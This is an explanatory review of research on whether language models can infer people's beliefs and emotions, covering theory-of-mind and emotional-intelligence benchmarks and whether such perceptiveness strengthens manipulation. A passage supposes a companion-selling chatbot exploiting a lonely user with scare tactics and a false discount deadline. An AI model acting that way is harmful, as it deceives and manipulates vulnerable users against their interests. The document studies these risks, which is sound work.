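# How well AI models read people, and whether that makes them better manipulators

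## What it means for a model to read people, and how the skill can help or harm them

Social perceptiveness is the ability to work out what a person believes, feels, wants or intends from what they say and do. The *Social Perceptiveness* entry in O*NET OnLine, the US database of occupations, gives examples ranging in difficulty from noticing that customers are angry because they have waited too long to counselling depressed patients in a crisis. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now show a good deal of this skill on tests, and newer models have tended to score higher.

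A model that can tell from a message that the writer is frightened or lonely can use this to comfort, teach, sell to or defraud them. Reading people is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning one that can be used for good or harm. O*NET OnLine's *Soft Skills Custom List* separates persuasion from social perceptiveness, and only experiments can show whether a model that improves at one also improves at the other.

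### Reading beliefs and reading feelings

Most tests of social perceptiveness measure either theory of mind or affect recognition. Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and using them to explain or predict behaviour. This definition, used in *ToMBench* (2024), a set of such tests for language models, goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978). In the classic test, the false-belief task, one character puts an object in a cupboard and leaves, a second character moves it, and the child or model being tested has to say where the first will look. Affect recognition means identifying a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or situation. Test-takers may have to name the emotion that a described event would cause, or the one shown in a photograph of a pair of eyes.

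A model can recognise a mental state and still fail to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three openly available models on short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed packet of mouldy food. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly identified what the characters were and were not aware of 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what they would do next only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and the model's errors must have been systematic. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state, accuracy rose to 63.2%. *Position* (2024) makes a similar distinction between literal theory of mind, which existing tests measure, and functional theory of mind, which a model shows when it acts well with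 a particular partner. In simple two-player games, models could be good at either and poor at the other. Planning theory of mind goes further, and involves finding out another person's mental state through interaction and using it to plan how to change their mind.

Empathy overlaps with these abilities. Cognitive empathy is understanding another person's feelings, and affective empathy is sharing them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes cognitive empathy as close to theory of mind, and the two kinds of empathy as relying on partly distinct systems in people. The meanings of these terms change when researchers apply them to machines. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines affective empathy as the ability to generate a response that fits the other person's state, so a model could have it without feeling anything.

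Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, kept the term's human meaning and gave models a questionnaire about their own emotional responses. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 14, while psychology undergraduates averaged about 45. The questionnaire is weak evidence about a machine, since Microsoft's Copilot scored zero, the same as the tiny model TinyLlama, although it did far better than TinyLlama on both written tests of cognitive empathy. The answers probably reflect how developers trained each model to talk about itself.

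Manipulation depends on cognitive rather than affective empathy, since a swindler has to know what the victim fears but doesn't have to share the fear. Williams and Rosman see an advantage in a model that understands feelings without sharing them, because it can give steady support without emotional fatigue. Research on people gives psychologists reason to be warier. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits tended to have less affective empathy (a correlation of −0.35). If shared feeling restrains people from exploiting one another and models lack it, the models' restraint has to come from training and from the rules of the products they run in.

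### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It may bypass reasoning by working outside the person's awareness, or override it by stirring up a fear or desire that the person notices. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate a friend by playing on their guilt without saying anything untrue.

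El-Sayed and colleagues accept that feelings can properly inform a decision, so under this definition a reply is not manipulative just because it stirs the reader's emotions. They also concede that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

The process of manipulation is harmful because it weakens a person's control over their own decision, whatever the outcome. Persuasion, whether rational or manipulative, can also have harmful outcomes. For example, good arguments for a healthier diet may lead someone towards an eating disorder. Outcomes depend heavily on circumstances that a developer cannot foresee, which is one reason El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process.

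A user might ask a chatbot how long leek soup keeps in the freezer and add, "I still cook for two out of habit." A perceptive reader will suspect that someone who used to share the meals has gone, and that the user is lonely. That could be wrong, since the other person may only be away for work. A caring reply would answer the soup question, acknowledge that the habit can be hard to lose, and offer recipes for one or a chance to talk. It might also suggest inviting a neighbour over.

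Now suppose the chatbot belongs to a company that sells subscriptions to an AI companion. It could use the same inference to exploit the user's loneliness, telling them that friends tend to drift away, that lonely evenings get worse, and, falsely, that a membership discount ends at midnight. Selling to the user can be acceptable. If the company also made single-portion meals, for example, the chatbot could mention them with their price and leave the user free to judge.

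That honest offer would still involve personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known or inferred about its recipient. El-Sayed and colleagues find little harm in personalisation itself, since someone with a history of burnout deserves to hear the arguments for rest that apply to them. But they warn that it can strengthen manipulation, for example when a manipulator targets an anxious person with frightening messages.

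The soup example also shows that either harm can occur without the other. The user might buy the companion under pressure and happen to enjoy it, so that only the process was harmful. Or the user might follow the friendly suggestion and invite the neighbour, but be rebuffed and feel worse than before.

Researchers need to measure a model's propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy for outcome harm. For the companion company's chatbot, propensity would be the share of replies to lonely users that contain a tactic such as the invented deadline. Efficacy would be the number of extra subscriptions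 compared with similar users who got a plain answer about soup.

A model can have high efficacy using only good arguments, and a model with high propensity may convince nobody. A propensity figure also applies only to the setting where it was measured. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) ranked leading models on five tasks and found an average correlation of 0.055 between the rankings, so a model's rank on one task was almost no help in predicting its rank on another.

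### Four steps of influence, and three hypotheses

Influence that uses social perceptiveness has four steps. The model infers the person's state, chooses a tactic, and delivers it, and the tactic either works or fails. A chatbot can mistake the grieving cook for a busy parent. It can detect the cook's loneliness but offer a discount code, which does nothing to help with it. It can choose a good tactic but write the message badly. Even if it gets all of this right, the message can fail because the reader has no money or has seen the trick before. A high score on a test of inference therefore doesn't directly show how well a model will do at the later steps.

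*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read people and how well they choose persuasive messages, using the same 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. In the first task, models read the original post and one reply, then forecast the poster's next belief, emotion and intention. In the second, they picked which of two replies had changed the poster's mind. The best model slightly beat the best human at picking the winning reply, but the best human was better at forecasting the poster's state. This suggests that a model can choose persuasive messages well without reading the person better than a human does. The evidence is thin, though, because only three people took part, and the best of them got 15 of 20 pairs right. Winning replies were also 56% longer on average, so simply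 preferring the longer reply would probably have helped.

Manipulation may require perceptiveness, be strengthened by it, or work largely without it. An experimenter could test these hypotheses by disrupting only the model's inferences about the recipient, for example by hiding all information about that person or by sending each person a message written for somebody else. If manipulation requires perceptiveness, it should stop working. If perceptiveness only strengthens it, manipulation should become less effective. If manipulation works largely without perceptiveness, a fixed script should do about as well as a tailored message.

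Research on people partly supports the view that perceptiveness strengthens manipulation. *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Côté and colleagues, 2011) found that considerate people were more helpful, and people with Machiavellian tendencies more harmful to those around them, when they knew how to regulate emotions. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*, a study in Germany and China, found that people who combined dark personality traits with skill at reading emotions from eyes used manipulative tactics most. However, the pattern varied greatly by gender and country, and participants reported their own tactics.

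The wider literature is mixed on whether emotional intelligence is linked to manipulation. *Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side?* (Davis and Nichols, 2016) describes one study that found a correlation of 0.29 between emotional intelligence and emotional manipulation, but only 0.07 among women, and another that found no significant correlation. The review leans towards finding a dark side because Davis and Nichols left out 14 studies that reported no statistically significant harmful effect.

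Other evidence fits the idea that manipulation doesn't require perceptiveness. Shukla and Upadhyay found that people with stronger Machiavellian traits, who deceive and exploit others more readily, scored slightly lower on cognitive empathy, with a correlation of −0.09. However, this correlation concerns people's inclination to manipulate, so we can learn little from it about how well perceptive people succeed when they try.

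Mass fraud can work without reading anyone individually. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, treats choosing victims as a classification problem, in which everyone who replies but never pays is an error that wastes the fraudster's effort. An absurd opening email drives sceptical readers away, so the people who answer are unusually likely to pay, even though the sender inferred nothing about them beforehand. This filter makes sense when a human has to conduct every later conversation. A fraudster whose chatbot can talk cheaply to everyone who replies has less need of it, and might gain more from reading each person well.

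Each of the three hypotheses could be true in some settings, since a mass email and a months-long romance fraud require different skills. If models become both more perceptive and more persuasive from one generation to the next, that doesn't show which hypothesis is right. Newer models also tend to know more facts and write more fluently, and either improvement could make them more persuasive.

### What a fair comparison of generations needs

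A model generation is a major release in a developer's series. Researchers compare generations on the same test, and the comparison is fair only if the models get the same items and prompts. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of clinical stories about social blunders, with four questions on each. It answered all four correctly for 39% of the stories. The same model reached 67% when the prompts included more context.

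A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score, provided that the humans are a suitable comparison. In Williams and Rosman's study, three models beat every human group on a test of stories about situations such as misunderstandings and white lies, but the best of those groups consisted of British eight-year-olds. Comparing models with people can also expose answering habits. *FriendBench* (2026) reports that Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people and traced one apparent advantage of a model to a response bias. A model that tends to answer "yes" looks perceptive wherever "yes" is correct, so researchers need matched items with the opposite answer.

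A test's answers must not have leaked into the models' training data. The final test set of SocialIQa, a widely used test of social common sense, is kept private for this reason. Outside researchers therefore use the 1,954 public development questions, which may well be in later models' training data. A test must also be hard enough to show improvement. The three models that beat the eight-year-olds all had perfect scores in every category, so the test could not measure any improvement in later models.

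Even with these conditions met, the answer key sets a limit. Take an invented test of 100 questions on which an older model scores 90% and a newer one 94%, and suppose that reasonable people could dispute the official answer to ten of the questions. The same two scores could arise in very different ways:

| Invented case | Model | Correct on 90 sound questions | Agrees with the key on 10 disputable ones | Reported score |
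|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older | 88 | 2 | 90% |
| A | Newer | 85 | 9 | 94% |
| B | Older | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| B | Newer | 90 | 4 | 94% |

In case A, the older model reads people better but scores lower because its answers differ from the key. In case B, the newer model is better by nine questions, more than twice the reported gap. Across all possible splits, the newer model could be anywhere from six sound questions behind to ten ahead. Chance adds more uncertainty. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between two such scores on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly four points. A longer test would reduce that error but would not correct the key.

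Mousavi and colleagues checked the public questions in the SocialIQa test by hand and found flaws in more than 28% of them, such as ambiguous wording or several equally plausible answers. On the full set, GPT-4 scored 81% and o1, a later OpenAI model, scored 80%. Removing the flawed questions left 1,378 and reversed the models' order, with GPT-4 scoring 90% and o1 scoring 92%.

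## Written tests of tracking beliefs and intentions

Most evidence on how well language models track beliefs and intentions comes from written tests, in which a model reads a story or conversation and answers questions about the people in it. Researchers can put the same questions to old and new models, so these tests are useful for comparing generations. They cover only the first step of influence, which is inferring another person's mental state.

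### The false-belief task and higher-order questions

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi and his mother keep their chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Wimmer and Perner asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he didn't see his mother move it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three-year-olds got this right, while 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

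*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) takes two requirements for such a test from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. First, the test-taker's knowledge has to differ from the character's, since otherwise a correct answer might only reflect what the test-taker believes. Second, no simpler process should lead to the right answer. The Maxi story meets the first requirement but is weak on the second, because a model that always names the first place mentioned would pass.

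A question about what one character believes is a first-order question. A second-order question concerns one character's belief about another's belief. *ToMChallenges* (2023), a set of false-belief stories for language models, separates the facts of such a story in a way that also fits Maxi's:

| Question | Order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate? | None (fact) | Green cupboard |
| Where does Maxi think it is? | First | Blue cupboard |
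| Where does his mother think it is? | First | Green cupboard |
| Where does his mother think Maxi thinks it is? | Second | Blue cupboard |
| Where does Maxi think his mother thinks it is? | Second | Blue cupboard |

The two second-order answers are the same for different reasons. The mother knows that Maxi missed the move, while Maxi doesn't know that anything has moved.

Beliefs can be nested further. In "I think that you believe that she knows", I have to represent your belief about her knowledge. This is second-order reasoning for me and third-order for anyone reading about me. People reason this way when they deceive one another. For example, a fraudster posing as a bank clerk has to keep track of what the customer believes the clerk can see.

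### Early successes and the alterations that broke them

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve many of the 40 false-belief tasks he had written, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Other researchers soon challenged this conclusion (Tong, Yue and colleagues, *CogToM*, 2026). In the best-known challenge, Tomer Ullman made small changes to tasks that GPT-3 had passed. In one, he made the container transparent, so the character could see what was inside. In another, he put the object on top of a container instead of inside it. These changes reverse the right answer but keep most of the story's wording. GPT-3 failed the altered tasks, and Ullman concluded that it did not really understand the principle behind the originals.

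Other results from the same period were also mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) recounts that most models tested in 2023 did worse than children aged seven to ten on a set of advanced tests. A year later, Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM reached adult or near-adult scores on higher-order questions. A model could therefore do well on questions about long chains of beliefs and still fail a test that required it to notice that a bag was transparent.

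Part of the disagreement came from differences between models. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on an adapted version of the Strange Stories, a test used on people. A character in a story might lie, joke or speak sarcastically, and the reader has to explain why. The performance of earlier and smaller models depended heavily on how many helpful cues the text contained, and irrelevant details sometimes misled them. GPT-4o did about as well as the human participants, even on the hardest versions.

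### FANToM and who knows what in a conversation

FANToM replaces the story with a conversation that people leave and rejoin. In one example, Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and the conversation moves on. The model, which has read the whole conversation, has to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is. The correct answer is that she doesn't know. The test has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions.

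Kim and colleagues asked about each missed piece of information in several ways. Besides answering the question about Kailey's belief, the model has to list everyone who could name the breed, then say yes or no for each person. It repeats both tasks after being told the breed. All these answers depend on knowing who was present. The strictest comparison with people leaves out one free-form question and counts a set of questions as correct only if the model gets all the others right. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers some of the questions correctly but misses others that need the same inference.

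On the FANToM test in 2023, GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 26.6% of question sets entirely right in June and 14.8% in October, although OpenAI gave the model the same version name both times. Meta's Llama-2 scored 0.4%. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller Google model, reached 53.7% after Kim and colleagues trained it on other FANToM conversations. Practice on the format therefore raised scores more than GPT-4's much greater general ability did, so a high score can partly reflect familiarity with the test.

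An independent researcher re-ran FANToM in 2026 on a sample of 174 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the strict measure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The table also includes models from the years between. De Haan and colleagues took those scores from a later study led by Kim.

| Test-taker | Year of results | Sets with every answer right |
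|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, step-by-step prompt | 2023 | 3.7% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 2023 | 14.8–26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 37.9% |
| o1-preview | 2025 | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 67.4% |
| Graduate students | 2023 | 87.5% |

The samples, prompts and graders varied, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, the 2026 re-run replaced the original automatic scoring rules with a language model as judge. It also used 12.3% as GPT-4's 2023 score, which leaves out the better results with step-by-step prompts, though the improvement is large even when measured from 26.6%.

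Some of it probably comes from the strict measure's requirement that a model answer every question in a set correctly. If a set has five questions and errors are independent, a model that gets each question right 80% of the time will get all five right in 33% of sets. At 90% per question this rises to 59%, and at 95% to 77%. Real errors tend to cluster, which weakens the effect, but a modest gain in reliability can still produce a big jump in the strict score.

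The remaining 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and people is also uncertain. The human figure comes from 11 computer science students who answered 32 sets between them and got 28 entirely right. If we treat the sets as independent, sampling error alone means the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points. The students also had fewer chances to make a mistake than the models did, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask them the yes-or-no questions. Newer models may have had an advantage of their own, since the conversations have been public since 2023 and could be in their training data.

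The 2026 models did much better when they chose between two descriptions of a person's belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on both tasks. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew the story. Elsewhere, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and failed to attribute a belief to a participant who could easily have formed it from a remark made in front of him.

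A few apparent errors may come from flaws in the test. In one conversation, Elena leaves and Nina arrives, but Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina missed an earlier discussion. The model answered that Collin thinks she heard it, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

### Broader tests and written-out beliefs

FANToM covers only one skill. CogToM, which Tong and colleagues presented in 2026, covers 46 kinds of task drawn mostly from psychology, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The team tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025, repeating each question with the options in five different orders. Llama-2 models scored between 45% and 55%, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Newer models also did well at smaller sizes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5,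 for example, beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2.

The average combines very uneven results. On tasks used in earlier tests, models averaged between 90% and 100% accuracy on a large share of questions, which leaves little room to detect further progress. Models did worst on two tasks that involve working out what someone else can see, such as imagining an arrangement of objects from another position. Their median accuracy on these was about 20%, slightly worse than guessing, although human experts nearly always agreed on the answers. This may be a weakness in spatial reasoning more than in understanding people, and it would hardly hinder a chatbot that communicates with users only through text.

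A weakness in linking sight to knowledge is more relevant. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests whether a model can judge if someone without access to a piece of information knows it, but 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master later. An older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, scored 5% on a task about differing food preferences that toddlers can do, and 71% on hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues suggest that models acquire these abilities from patterns in text. If so, there is no reason to expect models to develop them in the same order as children.

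In CogToM, models were also about 15% less accurate on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. The questions themselves may explain some of this gap. Before revision, two expert annotators chose the same answer for only 72% of the second-order questions, compared with 96% for ordinary questions about an object's location. Tong and colleagues revised or discarded the disputed items. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions and proposed the first answers, which could have given it an advantage, but Qwen3-235B did about as well without that advantage.

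A model can give the correct final answer and still be wrong about who believes what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, yet also state that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, which Bob has no reason to think. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal this error.

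Bawatneh and colleagues therefore had models write out the beliefs of every character in 895 stories taken from ToMBench. They scored each list against a reference list using F1, which combines the share of the model's statements that match the reference with the share of the reference list that the model included. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100 and answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Google's smaller Gemma-3 27B ranked second at writing out beliefs but last at answering questions.

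The score of 61.6 is not the share of beliefs understood. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 72.9 against human-written ones for 21 stories. A person who understood a story perfectly might therefore score well below 100. Lists also lose points for omitting the obvious. In one story, Xiao Hong has to persuade Xiao Li to give up a bigger office, and a list is incomplete if it doesn't say that they are colleagues. Scores also depend on the judge, and they rose by 14 to 19 points when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a different model.

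Models identified facts stated by the narrator more reliably than the beliefs of particular characters. When given a list of beliefs, they did relatively badly at labelling each one as private, shared by some characters or known to all. The best model got 75% of these labels right. Together with the errors in FANToM, these results suggest that models struggle mainly to track who has access to which information.

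### What reasoning models gained

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems that can be checked, such as those in mathematics. De Haan and colleagues gave the tests that most models had struggled with in 2023 to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, which they ran both with and without this reasoning step.

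The classic tasks had become too easy. All the models passed the first-order false-belief stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on a second-order one. On the Strange Stories, they made a few partial errors with sarcasm and double bluff, where a character tells the truth expecting not to be believed. One test even included the question of whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him.

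Ullman's alterations were a harder test. Because his examples had been public since 2023, de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new questions based on the same seven kinds of change. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without it. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and then writes a misleading label on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe his own label. When asked to explain, it corrected its answer.

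De Haan and colleagues think cases like this suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed but did not use it reliably. They connect this with research by Yue and colleagues, who found that reasoning training makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, without extending the range of problems they can solve. On this view, reasoning models became more consistent but did not learn a new kind of social reasoning. The FANToM results fit this view, since inconsistency lowers scores on the strict measure, and the gap between reasoning and other models was especially wide there. But reasoning alone was not enough, since OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored at most 1.9%.

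The explanation remains a hypothesis. De Haan and colleagues used few questions and did not test any model before and after reasoning training. Claude has still been through that training even when its reasoning is switched off, so it can't serve as the untrained version. A stronger study would give the untrained version many attempts at each question and check whether it finds, at least once, every answer that the trained version finds.

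No model fully passed either the transparent container or the object placed on top of something, two of the seven alterations. De Haan and colleagues think these require picturing the scene. Claude's written reasoning gives some support to a less generous explanation, that models recognise a familiar pattern and miss the detail that makes it inapplicable. In one of the stories it failed, Claude called the problem a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that usually goes with one.

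### When the character's belief is true

If models have learned to expect a false belief, they should make mistakes when the character has seen the object move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this on 17 models with public weights, using 12 stories in 16 versions each. In half of the versions, the character is present for the move and should look in the new place. They also varied whether the question said the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "goes" to get it.

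Larger models did better on questions about false beliefs and worse on questions about true ones. The pattern is clearest in the OLMo 2 family of models. Their training data is fully public, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could check that the stories were not in it. The table gives the share of correct answers after the main phase of training, where guessing would get 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes" | True belief, "goes" |
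|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56% | 69% | 4% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 19% | 54% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 35% | 83% | 75% |

With the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the original location 94% of the time when the character had missed the move and 81% of the time when the character had watched it. Its near-perfect false-belief score therefore came mostly from favoring the original location regardless of what the character had seen. The largest model showed a similar bias, but its answers depended more on what the character had seen. With "goes", it chose the original location 83% of the time when the character had missed the move and only 25% of the time when the character had watched it. Larger size brought some real improvement, but a test with only false beliefs would exaggerate it.

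The effect of "thinks" may come from how people ordinarily use the word. They tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when Alex might be wrong, and "Alex knows the shop is open" when they agree. Adults also respond to this cue and find the true-belief versions slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller than in models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues then isolated how the word changes the internal activity of one OLMo model. Adding this change to the model's activity on questions without "thinks" pushed its answers towards a false belief, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

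Reasoning models can have the same bias. On another false-belief test, ParaphrasedToMi, de Haan and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 100% and 36%. Its average was 8.5 points higher, even though its true-belief score was less than half of GPT-4o's. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, but o1's rose from 37% to 49%. A chatbot with this bias might wrongly assume that users have misunderstood something and correct them on things they already know.

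### Does success show a theory of mind?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that researchers have been testing for the wrong thing. A theory of mind, they say, is a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract enough to apply to any situation with the same structure. It should also be consistent, so that predicting an action from a mental state agrees with inferring the mental state from the action. An AI model could meet all three criteria without reasoning as people do.

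In the first test, a character called Jason has a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. He likes or dislikes apples and oranges, and has beliefs about which fruit each container holds. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in all 243 combinations of belief, desire and actual contents. It passed this test of coherence because its predictions agreed best with a formula that weighs all of Jason's beliefs and desires against the effort of walking. Simpler formulas that left out one of these matched its predictions less well.

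Muchovej and colleagues then moved the same problem to a film festival. They replaced the fruit with action films and romances, and the walk with a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. Every combination had an exact counterpart in the first test, so a model with an abstract theory of mind should have made matching predictions, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two tests had a correlation of only 0.48. Its inferences about what the character believed matched fairly well, at 0.78, but those about what the character wanted hardly matched, at 0.18. When given a mental state it had inferred from an action and asked to predict the action, GPT-4o also often predicted a different one. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

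The two settings may be less equivalent than Muchovej and colleagues assumed. A person might mind an 85-minute wait much more than a short walk, and they compared GPT-4o with a formula for human reasoning instead of measuring how consistent people are across the two settings. This objection is weaker against the consistency test, which stays within one setting. GPT-4o also answered without a reasoning step. If de Haan and colleagues are right that such a step makes models steadier, newer models might do better on these measures.

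One can also reply that risk depends on how a model behaves. De Haan and colleagues, following Alan Turing, treat a model as having a skill if it acts as if it does. If a chatbot correctly infers that a widower is lonely and uses this to sell him something, the harm is the same whether or not the inference came from a causal theory. Muchovej and colleagues themselves expect that future models may become more socially proficient without acquiring a theory of mind.

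They answer that the mechanism matters because it determines how far the skill will generalise. A model with a real theory of mind would make sensible judgments in situations unlike anything in its training data, while a model without one might fail there without warning. That risk is a strong reason not to trust an assistant in unusual circumstances, but it limits manipulation less, because loneliness, debt and fear of illness are common and people often write about them. A manipulator can also choose familiar situations and avoid those where the model fails, whereas a doctor or teacher has to deal with whoever turns up.

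Even a perfect score on these tests would show only that a model can read a situation laid out for it. The MindGames experiments, discussed later, test a further skill called planning theory of mind.

### Which results cover newer models

Developers release models faster than researchers test them, and the findings differ in how recent they are:

| Finding | Newest models tested | Result on those models |
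|---|---|---|
| Small alterations cause failures | GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini | No model fully passed two of seven kinds |
| Models trail people on FANToM's strict measure | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap much smaller than in 2023 |
| Models are weak at linking sight to knowledge | GPT-5.1 | 62% on the See-Know Task |
| Written-out beliefs contain errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | F1 score of 61.6 |
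| Models wrongly expect false beliefs | o1, o3-mini and open models | Strong in some, weaker in others |
| Predictions and inferences are inconsistent | GPT-4o | Tested on this model only |

Models from 2023 or earlier did worse overall than much newer ones on each kind of test behind the first three findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all of their models in the table. Given the trend, the gap on FANToM has more likely narrowed than widened since the re-run. It is harder to predict whether newer models would show the inconsistency that Muchovej and colleagues found, because that finding rests on a single model from 2024.

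## Tests of recognising and understanding emotions

Tests of emotional understanding measure how well a model can judge what people feel. A model can work out that a colleague hasn't yet heard about her dismissal and still misjudge how she will take the news. These tests are harder to mark than false-belief tests. The right answer to the Maxi story follows from what he saw, but the events in a story rarely determine what someone feels, so the test's writers have to decide which answers count as right.

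### How an emotional intelligence test works

An ability test of emotional intelligence consists of problems to solve, unlike a questionnaire in which people rate themselves. The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) has 42 problems. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key is based on appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion arises from a particular way of judging a situation. Relief arises when something unpleasant ends, so "relief" is the correct answer. The score is the share of correct answers.

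Other tests use different methods to set their answer keys. The table covers the STEU and four more tests, including two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which is set in the workplace. The last column shows the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | Task | Source of the right answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the emotion a situation causes, or the cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory | 20% |
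| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Typical cues for each emotion, from theory and research | 20% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone who is upset | Experts | 25% |
| GECo, regulation | Choose two of four thoughts to have when upset | Theory of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 50% |
| GECo, management | Choose how to respond to another person's emotion | Theory of conflict management | 20% |

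Some answer keys are easier to dispute than others. In a GEMOK-Blends story, Rachel is at her favourite band's concert, her heart beats faster, and she wishes the moment could last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness", and many readers would accept either. The GECo management test prevents a model from scoring well by always choosing the same strategy. Its five options represent accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding, and each is correct in exactly four of the 20 questions, so a model that always gave way to the other person would score only 20%.

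### Models against people on five standard tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave all five tests to six models: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original validation studies averaged 56%. Guessing would average about 27%.

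Those people were mostly university students, with some university staff and paid online workers, and the size of the models' lead depends on the comparison group. Williams and Rosman also used the STEU, and compared models with psychology students at the University of Sydney. GPT-4o scored 80% and the students 71%, a difference of about four questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%.

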